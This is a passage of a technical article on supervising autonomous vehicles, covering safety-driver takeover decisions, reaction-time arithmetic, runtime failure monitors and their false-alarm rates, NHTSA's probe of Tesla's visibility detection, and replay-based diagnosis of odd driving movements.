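Chu and colleagues see a risk in such instinctive decisions, and they are right when the takeover itself is dangerous. But when braking or steering is safe, many mistaken takeovers are to be expected under the rule. Blame also complicates the choice. One driver explained that if you take over just before an accident, the company may hold you partly responsible, but if you don't, you have failed to do your job.

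The interviews also suggest that safety drivers are better placed to notice a strange movement than to explain it. Most companies taught them little about the software. When something went wrong, they tended to suspect the hardware first, and one said he would check the radar and cameras if the car suddenly stalled. Such a check can reveal a faulty sensor but not a policy that has learned the wrong cue. Another problem persisted even though a driver had reported it several times at the same junction.

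### When the car does nothing strange

A supervisor who waits for a strange movement can miss a danger that comes without one. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this with drivers on a Swedish test track. The car seemed to drive itself reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the test car kept driving towards it. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object, although they had received reminders to watch the road and instructions on the system's limits.

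Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues examined the same 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). The drivers could glimpse the object from a crest when they were about 11 seconds away from it. The vehicle in front then hid the object until that vehicle pulled out, when the drivers were about 3 seconds away. The stationary car was an inflatable dummy, and a safety driver sat in the back.

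Afterwards, 46 of the drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, 26 reported low trust and 4 were in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and about half of them never steered. The median low-trust driver began to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.10 seconds for the median high-trust driver.

Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the others (9 of 30, compared with 12 of 46). According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act.

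The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings. A test track with one other vehicle also isn't normal traffic. Still, the drivers who crashed saw the object in time to avoid it. They apparently took the car's steady driving as a sign that it was about to respond. A wobble might have helped by giving them a reason to doubt the car.

### What a status display changes

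Remote operators have less information because they can't feel the car move. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to act as remote operators and watch video from three to nine simulated cars at once. The cars sometimes stopped, and participants had to decide which ones needed help. For each car, the screen showed a timer, a short text explaining the stop and a coloured border. After ten seconds the border usually turned amber, meaning the stop was probably temporary.

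The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene. The correlation between the length of a stop and the share of people who intervened was 0.828, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to unease about an unresolved situation and a general preference for acting over waiting. It was also partly good judgement, because the stops they had designed to need intervention lasted 51 seconds on average and the ordinary ones about 19. The length of a stop misled people when passengers were getting in or out. Those stops lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for more than half of the needless interventions.

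Participants in Bogg and Birrell's study intervened more often without the amber border alert, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected people to miss more stuck cars without it, but the alert had apparently reassured them in both cases. The evidence is limited because the researchers removed the alert from only one stop in each trial, always the last one for that car.

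The text had a stronger influence. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the text was a request for help and held back 94% of the time when it wasn't, so their decisions were about as good as the messages. Bogg and Birrell recommend a reassuring message when the car is performing as expected and none when its confidence is low. But a policy that has learned to stay stopped because the car is already stationary may show no sign of low confidence.

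Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays for drivers. In a simulator, 48 people each faced six *silent failures*, in which the car failed to handle a hazard and gave no warning. One group had no display. The others had a display projected onto the view ahead, which showed the car's planned path, boxes around the objects it had detected, or both. Wang and colleagues cite the 2018 Uber crash, in which the safety operator was unaware of the hazard, as an example of a silent failure on a real road.

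The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path raised their trust most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. More trust can also be a risk, since the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track tended to be those who trusted the car more.

The simulated displays also made the failures visible, by leaving the box off a pedestrian or showing a path that ran straight into one. Real faults can be harder to spot. The NVIDIA model that registered obstacles and still planned paths into them might have drawn a correct box around each one, in which case the planned path would have been the more useful display.

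### How much time there is

A supervisor has to make all these judgements quickly. A car 1.85 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.875 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.7 metres per second, it reaches the line in 0.875/0.7 = 1.25 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car drifting this fast is pointing only 1.3 degrees off course, and it travels 38 metres before it reaches the line.

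The driver has less than 1.25 seconds to decide, because the car keeps drifting briefly after the driver starts to steer back. If the driver can steer back with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car moves another 12 centimetres before the drift stops, so the driver has to start steering within about 1.08 seconds to stay in the lane.

Many published takeover times are measured from a clear signal. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, measures them from the system's takeover request. A strange movement comes with no request, so the driver first has to notice it. By the time the car has drifted 20 centimetres, which could still pass for normal movement within the lane, 0.29 seconds have passed.

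Experiments with silent failures are therefore a better guide. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) tested 32 people in a simulator whose car left its lane in a bend, as the researchers had seen real cars do. Drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. All of them ended up in the oncoming lane. In the real cars, the warning to take over had appeared only after the car crossed the centre line.

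Paula and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane on a straight road. Drivers who were supervising the system took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, while those who were driving themselves took 0.69 seconds. Applied to the drifting car, these times give the following results:

| Driver | Time before steering | Where the side of the car ends up |
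|---|---|---|
| Driving manually, average | 0.69 s | 27 cm inside the line |
| Supervising in a bend, fastest | 1.18 s | 7 cm over the line |
| Supervising on a straight road, average | 1.27 s | 14 cm over the line |
| Supervising in a bend, slowest | 1.74 s | 47 cm over the line |

A car that crosses the line can still avoid a crash. If there is a car of the same width in the centre of the next lane, the drifting car takes 2.5 seconds to touch it, and the driver has about 2.3 seconds to start steering. Shen and colleagues found that the supervising drivers' response times had a standard deviation of 0.61 seconds. If those times followed a bell curve, about 40% of drivers would stay in the lane, 56% would cross the line but miss the other car, and 4% would hit it. Very slow responses tend to be more common than in a bell curve, so the share who hit the other car would probably be higher.

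In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) gave simulator drivers steering faults of many strengths on a bend. They described each fault by how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody reacted. Milder faults made the car drift more slowly, which gave drivers more time, but drivers also responded later and so lost part of that benefit. A distracting memory task also changed their responses. Mole and colleagues used these results to build a model, which predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

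The danger also continues after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in normal traffic in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement.

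The takeovers did not necessarily make things worse, since drivers tend to take over when a gap is already shrinking, and brakes need time to take effect. But a supervisor who waits until the gap looks barely sufficient acts too late.

Drivers also have to choose the right response. In a second scenario, Paula and colleagues simulated phantom braking, which a driver can override by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 drivers, 25 failed to override it, even though half of the 32 had received instructions like those in a car's manual. Pressing the accelerator while the car is braking goes against what drivers normally do in an emergency.

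### A late motorway exit

In August 2026, Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric vehicle news site Electrek, described taking control from his Tesla's self-driving system in *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch*. The car was travelling at 110 km/h at night on an empty motorway in Quebec, and the road was dry and clearly marked. As the car passed under an exit sign, its right indicator came on and it began to pull towards the shoulder. It had already passed the exit ramp, and Lambert believed it was heading for the ditch.

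The speed display fell from 110 to 109, 107 and then 104 km/h before Lambert grabbed the wheel. FSD switched off at 102. He doesn't give times, but if the car was slowing at 1 metre per second squared, he took over about 1.7 seconds after it began to slow. That is later than the 1.25 seconds in the lane example, even though he was ready to take control. The shoulder probably gave him some extra room.

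The movement was easier to judge than a wobble, because the indicator showed what the car was about to do and no hidden hazard could justify taking an exit it had already passed. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees said that when the car stopped for no reason, they would want to step in if other cars were around. That works for an odd stop, but it would have been a bad guide here because the danger was the ditch, and an empty road was no protection against that.

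Lambert had driven thousands of kilometres in similar conditions without having to intervene, and he wrote that "that confidence is the whole trap". This is one driver's account, and nobody knows whether the car would have steered back by itself. But even if it would have done so nine times out of ten, the chance of a crash was about a hundred times the threshold.

### Whether to wait

Lambert's takeover may have prevented a crash, but it also kept engineers from getting the best evidence of what the car would have done. The company that wanted later takeovers therefore had a valid reason. If a car drifts 30 centimetres and a safety driver corrects it, engineers can't tell from the drive alone whether the car was about to recover or leave the road.

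Waiting also avoids some of the harm that needless takeovers do. A driver who brakes for every odd movement may get hit from behind, and one who gets tired of intervening may stop using a system that would have made some journeys safer. The safety drivers in China added that they learned a car's limits mainly by trial and error, and that training had helped them much less.

Developers can often find out what the car would have done next without the risk of asking the driver to delay taking over. If the policy outputs a path, the recording already shows the path the car had planned when the driver took over. Engineers can also replay the scene in a simulator and let the policy continue. Neither check is conclusive, since the policy might have changed the path and simulators have faults. Even so, developers should try both before asking a driver to wait on a public road.

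Asking drivers to wait also distorts the record of takeovers. Lambert notes that takeovers become rarer either when the software improves or when drivers stop intervening, and that Tesla publishes nothing that would let outsiders tell which has happened. If a movement ends well on an empty road, the safety driver learns only that it did no harm that time, as did the passenger in Austin who said that it "wasn't a safety issue".

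Above all, a driver or supervisor may not have time to wait. In the drifting car, a driver who reacts as fast as someone driving manually has to begin reacting by the time the car has drifted 27 centimetres. A supervisor who needs 1.27 seconds to react would have to begin before the drift started. Watching a fault develop therefore requires much more room than a normal lane provides, which in practice means a test track or a simulator.

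## Detecting dangerous movements while the car is driving

A *runtime monitor* is software that tracks the policy during driving and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can read the camera images, the policy's plans and sometimes its internal numbers many times a second, whereas a driver who feels the wheel twitch can't tell what happened inside the policy.

Most monitors compute a single score from the data they read and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ mainly in how they compute the score, and each kind of score misses certain failures.

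### Detecting unfamiliar images

One approach is to check whether the camera images look like those in the training data. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a monitor called SelfOracle. It uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. Because the autoencoder has practised only on normal driving, it rebuilds a sunny road well and a snowy one badly. For an image *x* with width *W*, height *H* and *C* colour channels, and its rebuilt version *x′*, the score is the average squared difference between them:

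d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

SelfOracle averages this score over several images so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm. To choose the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and took the score that only a small share ε of normal images should exceed. In their example, the distribution has a mean of 0.038, and the threshold is 0.056 if ε is 5% and 0.065 if ε is 1%.

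They tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three steering networks on three tracks, while rain, snow, fog and darkness came and went. The best all-round version gave these results:

| Setting | Failures detected | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, unusual conditions | Correct alarms, unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 12% | 28% |
| ε = 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5% | 32% |

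A failure here means the car crashes or leaves the road. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its results table gives 4.6%.

The false-alarm rates are for stretches of about three seconds, and an hour contains about 1,200 of those. A rate of 4.6% therefore means about 55 false alarms an hour in good weather, while 0.2% means two or three.

Stocco and colleagues report warnings up to six seconds ahead but advise caution about this figure. The simulated weather changed gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. An early alarm may have responded to the rain rather than to anything the policy was about to do.

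An unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested several monitors on simulated robots closing a box. When the box had an unfamiliar size or shape, the robots succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors measured how unfamiliar the scene was, and they raised an alarm in all of those successful runs.

A policy can also fail in a familiar scene, and then SelfOracle has little to detect because it never looks at the policy.

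### Comparing copies of the policy

A monitor can instead measure how uncertain the policy is. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained several copies of a steering network on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Every copy receives the same image, and the score is the spread of their steering angles *a₁* to *a_N* around the mean *ā*:

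σ² = (1/N) · Σ (a_i − ā)²

The copies tend to agree on familiar images because the training data pushes them all towards the same answer, but nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones.

Grewal and colleagues also tried a version that needs only one network. It switches off a random 5% of the network's units, processes the image, and repeats this 32 times with different units switched off, which made it slower than running ten copies. They compared both methods with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which looks at the parts of the image that influence the steering. The test contained 265 failures, some in bad weather and some in sunshine with deliberately faulty policies:

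| Monitor | Detected in extreme weather | Detected in milder weather | Detected with faulty policy in sunshine | Correct alarms overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |
| Units switched off at random | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle's drop from 95% to 57% confirms its blind spot. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each was measured at the threshold that worked best for that method in the test.

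Ten copies detected every failure one second ahead, 98% two seconds ahead and 88% three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, the speed of the test. An automatic brake could stop the car in that time, since stopping from 30 mph at 6 metres per second squared takes 2.2 seconds. Supervising drivers in the crosswind experiment took another 1.27 seconds on average to respond, so a human supervisor would need about 3.5 seconds and might not stop in time. At 110 km/h, even the automatic brake would need about five seconds.

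These driving tests are now mainly of historical interest. The networks only controlled steering, on tracks without other traffic, and each copy was smaller than 5 megabytes. Running ten copies took under 5 milliseconds per image, but ten copies of a current driving policy would need far more computation. The detection rates may not carry over to current policies, but the blind spots probably do, because they follow from how the scores work.

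The main weakness of this method is that it misses errors that all the copies share. For example, if all ten copies learn to wait for the brake indicator, their spread will be zero while the car drives into an obstacle. The method is more likely to catch habits that vary with the random seed, as some did in Codevilla and colleagues' policies.

The method can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If five copies turn the wheel 90 degrees for a left turn and five go straight, the standard deviation is 45 degrees, even if both routes are safe.

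### Checking each plan against the last

Plan switching calls for a monitor that compares successive plans. The TPC metric does this for single paths, but a policy that chooses its path partly at random may produce two different paths without anything being wrong. Agia and colleagues therefore had the policy generate a whole batch of plans at each step. Successive plans overlap in time, so the monitor can compare the two batches over the period that both cover:

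η_t = Σ D(earlier batch, later batch)

*D* measures how much the two batches differ as a whole, and the monitor adds up the differences from the start of the run. A slight but constant jitter therefore raises the score in the same way as one large change.

On the box-closing task, this check detected 99% of erratic failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs. It detected only 44% of failures in which the robot acted steadily but did the wrong thing, such as confidently putting an object in the wrong place, because each plan was consistent with the last.

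To catch failures the first check missed, Agia and colleagues added a large model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two checks detected 93% of the steady failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In a small test with a real robot pushing a chair, the checks caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

This second check is hard to transfer to a car. The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 200 metres in that time. Newer models may be faster, but the check would still measure progress, and a car driving smoothly along the wrong side of the road is making good progress towards its destination. A driving version would have to judge whether the manoeuvre is safe and legal, which is much of what the policy itself has to work out.

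Researchers also disagree about how much computation the first check takes. Agia and colleagues call it negligible. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 1.45 seconds per step with batches of 256 plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own method. In their tests, the consistency check usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

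The batch comparison can also miss one kind of plan switching. If a policy has an even chance of choosing left or right at every step, successive batches look alike, half left and half right, so the score stays low while the car's actual path keeps changing. Comparing only the paths the car follows would reveal the switching, but would also raise an alarm when the policy changes its plan for a good reason.

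### Setting a threshold from normal driving

Developers usually set the threshold from successful drives because failures are rare and too varied to collect. A common method is *conformal prediction*, which uses only the ranking of the scores, without fitting a curve to them.

In a simple version, the developer records the highest score from each of *n* successful drives and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below δ, the threshold is the score at position

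k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 drives and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the next successful drive is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate takes many drives, at least 999 for a rate of 0.1%. Agia and colleagues had only ten successful runs for setting the threshold in their test with the chair, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

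The guarantee also assumes that new drives come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so a threshold set using summer drives carries no guarantee in winter. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all drives. If 5% of drives are at night, a monitor could raise an alarm on every night drive and none by day, and still meet its 5% limit. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the developer used no failures to set the threshold.

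FAIL-Detect, a monitor by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs of robot arms. In its best version, a network learns to turn familiar observations into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. Unfamiliar observations produce numbers further from zero, and the monitor uses the squared distance from zero as its score. The threshold changes during the task because a score that is normal for picking up a towel may be abnormal for folding it.

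The best scores reached an average balanced accuracy across tasks of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues picked the best of several scores separately for each task, so a developer could expect slightly lower accuracy from any single score.

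They then changed the conditions, for example by giving a real robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. Most methods, using thresholds set under normal conditions, flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues add that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. New thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better. A car would need such runs for each kind of weather and road, and its developer would have none for conditions they hadn't expected.

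Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and used the camera images less. A monitor, like a policy, can therefore learn the wrong cue.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose that 1 wobble in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that it will end in a crash unless someone steps in. A monitor detects 90% of the dangerous wobbles and raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. For 100,000 wobbles, this gives:

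| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or 1.8%. In general, if *b* is the share of wobbles that are dangerous, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

P(dangerous | alarm) = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Detecting every dangerous wobble would raise the share of correct alarms only to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, but it would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is that low, a developer would need to test it on about 3,300 harmless wobbles without a false alarm.

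The published tests look better than this partly because failures were common in them. In SelfOracle's tests under unusual conditions, about 6% of the stretches led up to a failure, and 28% of alarms were correct. If only 1 stretch in 1,000 led up to a failure, about 0.6% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is correct 1.8% of the time can still be worth acting on, because a 1.8% chance of a crash is 18 times the 0.1% threshold for taking over. When there is no alarm, the chance falls to about a tenth of that threshold. But a person who gets about 55 false alarms for each correct one may stop responding. People can also be too reassured when no alarm sounds, just as an amber alert reassured remote operators even when a car needed help.

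A developer could require two monitors to agree before the car raises an alarm. If each has the rates above and their mistakes are independent, the pair detects 81% of dangerous wobbles with false alarms for 0.25% of harmless ones, and about 24% of alarms are correct. But the mistakes are rarely independent. A strange shadow, for example, can both make an image look unfamiliar and make copies of the policy disagree, which would trigger monitors that check for either. Agia and colleagues instead raised an alarm if either of their two checks did, which catches more failures but adds false alarms.

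### Which monitors detect which causes

The following table gives the likely result for each cause, inferred from how the scores work rather than from a test comparing them on these causes.

| Cause | Unfamiliar images | Disagreement between copies | Plan consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan switching at an ordinary junction | Misses it | Often detects it | Usually detects it |
| Weaving caused by delay | Misses it | Misses it | May detect large weaves |
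| Wrong cue that all the recordings share | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Glare or fog that is rare in the training data | Detects it | Often detects it | Detects it only if the plans become erratic |

Weaving is hard for these monitors to detect because each steering command may be right for the position given to the policy but take effect too late. A much simpler monitor could measure the car's distance from the lane centre and check whether each swing is smaller than the last.

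There would usually be time for this. In the earlier example with a one-second delay, each weave is 41% larger than the one before, so a weave that starts at 10 centimetres takes about six cycles, or half a minute, to reach the lane line 85 centimetres away. The monitor could raise the alarm after two or three cycles.

All three kinds of monitor could fail to warn of a confident error before a crash. The NVIDIA model that planned paths into stationary obstacles could do so in an ordinary-looking scene, with a steady plan. If copies of it had learned the same habit from the same data, they would also agree with one another.

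To detect an error like this, a monitor has to check the plan against the road. It could use a separate obstacle detector to test whether the planned path would hit anything. This works best if the detector has its own training data and its own sensor, because sun glare that blinds a camera affects every system that depends on that camera.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's cars already have a runtime monitor for one of these causes. When the company began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises concerns, based on the crashes it reviewed, that the system fails at one or both tasks.

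In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD handles poor visibility, and it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, and was examining six more. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact, which is too late for a driver who needs more than a second to begin steering.

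Monitors did best in extreme weather in the simulator tests, so poor visibility should be among the easier things to detect. But glare and dust are common on real roads, so a monitor may not flag them as unfamiliar, even when they hide the car ahead. Tesla's system also seems to work differently from SelfOracle. In its questions, NHTSA describes the system as a classifier that learned from examples of particular conditions, and such a classifier may miss conditions that are rare or absent in its examples.

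Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge a monitor. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests the system's thresholds and its numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

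Two other NHTSA questions concern the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the phantom braking they cause, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases. The question implies that some phantom braking may come from a monitor rather than the driving policy. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a correct one.

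In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence of its contents. But radar can often detect a vehicle through glare or dust, which would make it the kind of separate sensor needed to check the plan.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and needless braking. Answers to the questions about thresholds and alarm counts were still due on 12 August.

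The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that NHTSA has to complete this stage before it can seek a recall, and that the stage typically takes up to 18 months. On that schedule, it would end by September 2027. The public may never see the alarm counts, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

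## Finding the cause of a movement afterwards

A monitor's alarm rarely identifies the cause of a movement. Engineers who investigate afterwards have more time, and they often have a recording of the camera images, the policy's output and the steering. Their most direct method is to replay the recorded scene with one thing changed and see whether the movement still happens.

Engineers should first replay the recording without changing anything. If the movement doesn't recur, its absence from a later, altered replay is weak evidence that the alteration removed the cause. A policy that starts each plan from random numbers may repeat the movement only sometimes, even with the same software and images. If the movement recurs in one replay out of 20 on average, engineers need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

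The simplest replay is open-loop, which runs the policy on the real images but is poor at finding the cause of weaving. The recording shows the car swinging from side to side, so the policy will command the same corrections even if the fault was in the steering. To investigate weaving, engineers need a closed-loop replay, in which a simulator built from the recording produces new images as the car moves.

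### One wobble, three tests

Suppose a car passes an exit at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its steering wheel swings right and left three times, taking about 2.5 seconds each time, and then settles. The shadow of a bridge lies across the lane where the exit begins. The policy may have switched between staying on the road and taking the exit, the steering may have responded too late, or the shadow may have misled the policy.

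To test for plan switching, engineers look at the scores of the candidate paths. If the score for "exit" rose above the score for "stay" just before each swing to the right, switching is a plausible cause. But the weaving could also be causing the score changes, because a car that swings right sees more of the exit, which may raise that path's score. Engineers can check by making the simulated car keep to its first choice. If the weaving stops, it depended on the switching. They still won't know why the scores were so close, or whether the policy would settle on a path in time at another exit.

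Investigators test the control loop by changing the steering delay. In the simple model of a car that corrects quickly, when the delay is 0.46 seconds, each weave at this speed lasts 2.5 seconds and the weaving never fades. With a delay of 0.40 seconds, each weave should be about half the size of the one before, and with 0.50 seconds, about 41% larger. If the simulated wobble follows this pattern, delay is part of the explanation, but it may not have started the wobble, because a shorter delay can also calm swings that began for another reason. Changing the speed is a less clean test because it also changes how quickly the car passes the exit and the shadow.

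To test whether a car wobbled because its policy responded to a wrong cue, such as a shadow, engineers can remove the shadow from the images and rerun the policy. If the wobble stops, either the shadow contributed to it or the editing disturbed the policy. To help tell these apart, the engineers can also repaint the same patch of road in the images but leave the shadow in. If the wobble continues without the shadow, the shadow may still matter, because a second cue, such as a faded lane line, could be enough to cause the wobble.

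Imagine that the engineers run each version 100 times, with these results:

| Replay | Runs with the wobble |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 62 |
| Policy keeps to its first plan | 5 |
| Steering delay 0.06 seconds shorter | 58 |
| Shadow removed | 11 |
| Same patch repainted, shadow kept | 60 |
| Shadow added to a road with no exit | 3 |

The differences between 62, 60 and 58 could easily be due to chance, so neither the repainting nor the delay seems to matter much. The shadow apparently brings the scores for "exit" and "stay" close together, and the policy then switches between them. Either removing the shadow or preventing the switching alone stops most of the wobbles, so neither is the only cause.

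One remedy, making the policy keep its first plan, would stop the wobble in this scene, but a shadow could still influence which plan it chose, and the car might then take the wrong exit smoothly. The results also cover only one scene. To find out whether the movement is benign, the engineers have to place the shadow where a wrong choice would be dangerous, such as at a left turn across oncoming traffic.

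### Where replay becomes unreliable

All of this depends on the simulator. NVIDIA tested a driving policy in one called AlpaSim (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). AlpaSim reconstructs a 3D scene from a real drive and generates new camera views when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does.

This makes AlpaSim a poor way to judge phantom braking. If the policy brakes where the real car did not, the replayed vehicle behind keeps going and may hit it, although a real driver might have slowed down. NVIDIA therefore also reports a score that excludes close encounters from behind. But a rear-end crash is the main danger of phantom braking, so that score can't show how serious the braking was.

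The generated images are also less reliable far from the recorded path. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from that path. The centre of the next lane is typically about 3.5 metres away, so a car that swerves across one lane is already near the limit. Replay therefore works less well for large swerves than for small wobbles, although large swerves are usually more dangerous.

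Editing the images adds another source of error. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that remove objects from driving images. Five people rated the results, and the best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It could also remove an object's shadow and reflections. The researchers still discarded some edits, such as those that removed a car but left the red glow of its tail-lights.

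An image that looks real to a person may still contain flaws that affect a policy. comma.ai's early policy, for example, learned to use the distortions in its simulator as cues. The control with the repainted patch would catch some of the errors these flaws cause, but not those that appear only when the shadow is gone.

### Heat maps and internal signals

Replay tests only the causes that engineers think of. A heat map can suggest others by highlighting the parts of an image that seem to influence the policy. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an early version, in which a network was trained to steer from camera images. The network gave each region of the image a weight, called attention, and the weights formed the heat map.

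High attention doesn't prove that a region affects the steering, so Kim and Canny added a second step. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), they sampled points from the heat map, grouped them into clusters and outlined each cluster. They then masked one outlined region at a time and removed it from the explanation if the network's prediction didn't change. On three datasets with 16 hours of driving in total, the remaining regions included many features that human drivers also use.

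Masking is a small version of the shadow test and has some of the same weaknesses. A masked patch can itself be an unusual input for the network, and masking one of two redundant cues may change nothing. A heat map shows which part of the image had influence, but not which feature in that part. If the bridge's shadow falls on a lane line, the highlighted region contains both. According to the survey, a heat map may not be enough for a developer working on the steering.

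Heat maps made by changing the image also did better than attention maps in more recent work on robots. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 robot episodes, in which researchers altered parts of the image irrelevant to the task. A good heat map should change most when the robot's action changes most. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for maps made by changing the image, depending on the type of alteration, and from 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps.

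Engineers can also look at signals deeper inside the network, but a policy may hold information that it doesn't use, as Cercola and colleagues found with obstacle information in Alpamayo-1.5. An internal signal for "shadow" would show only that the policy had detected the shadow. To find out whether the shadow affected the steering, the engineers would have to change the signal and see whether the steering changed.

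### Policies that write down their reasons

According to Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, Wayve introduced LINGO-2 in 2024 as a way to explain and determine driving behaviour. LINGO-2 is a policy that comments on its own driving, and it was the first model combining vision, language and action that a company tested on public roads. One network turns the camera images into tokens, and a language model combines them with the car's speed and route to produce a path and a commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*.

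*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce this kind of commentary and the path from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the commentary. In *SimLingo* (2025), Renz, Chen and colleagues, several of them from Wayve, argue that answering questions about a scene is useful for driving only if the answers are aligned with the car's actions.

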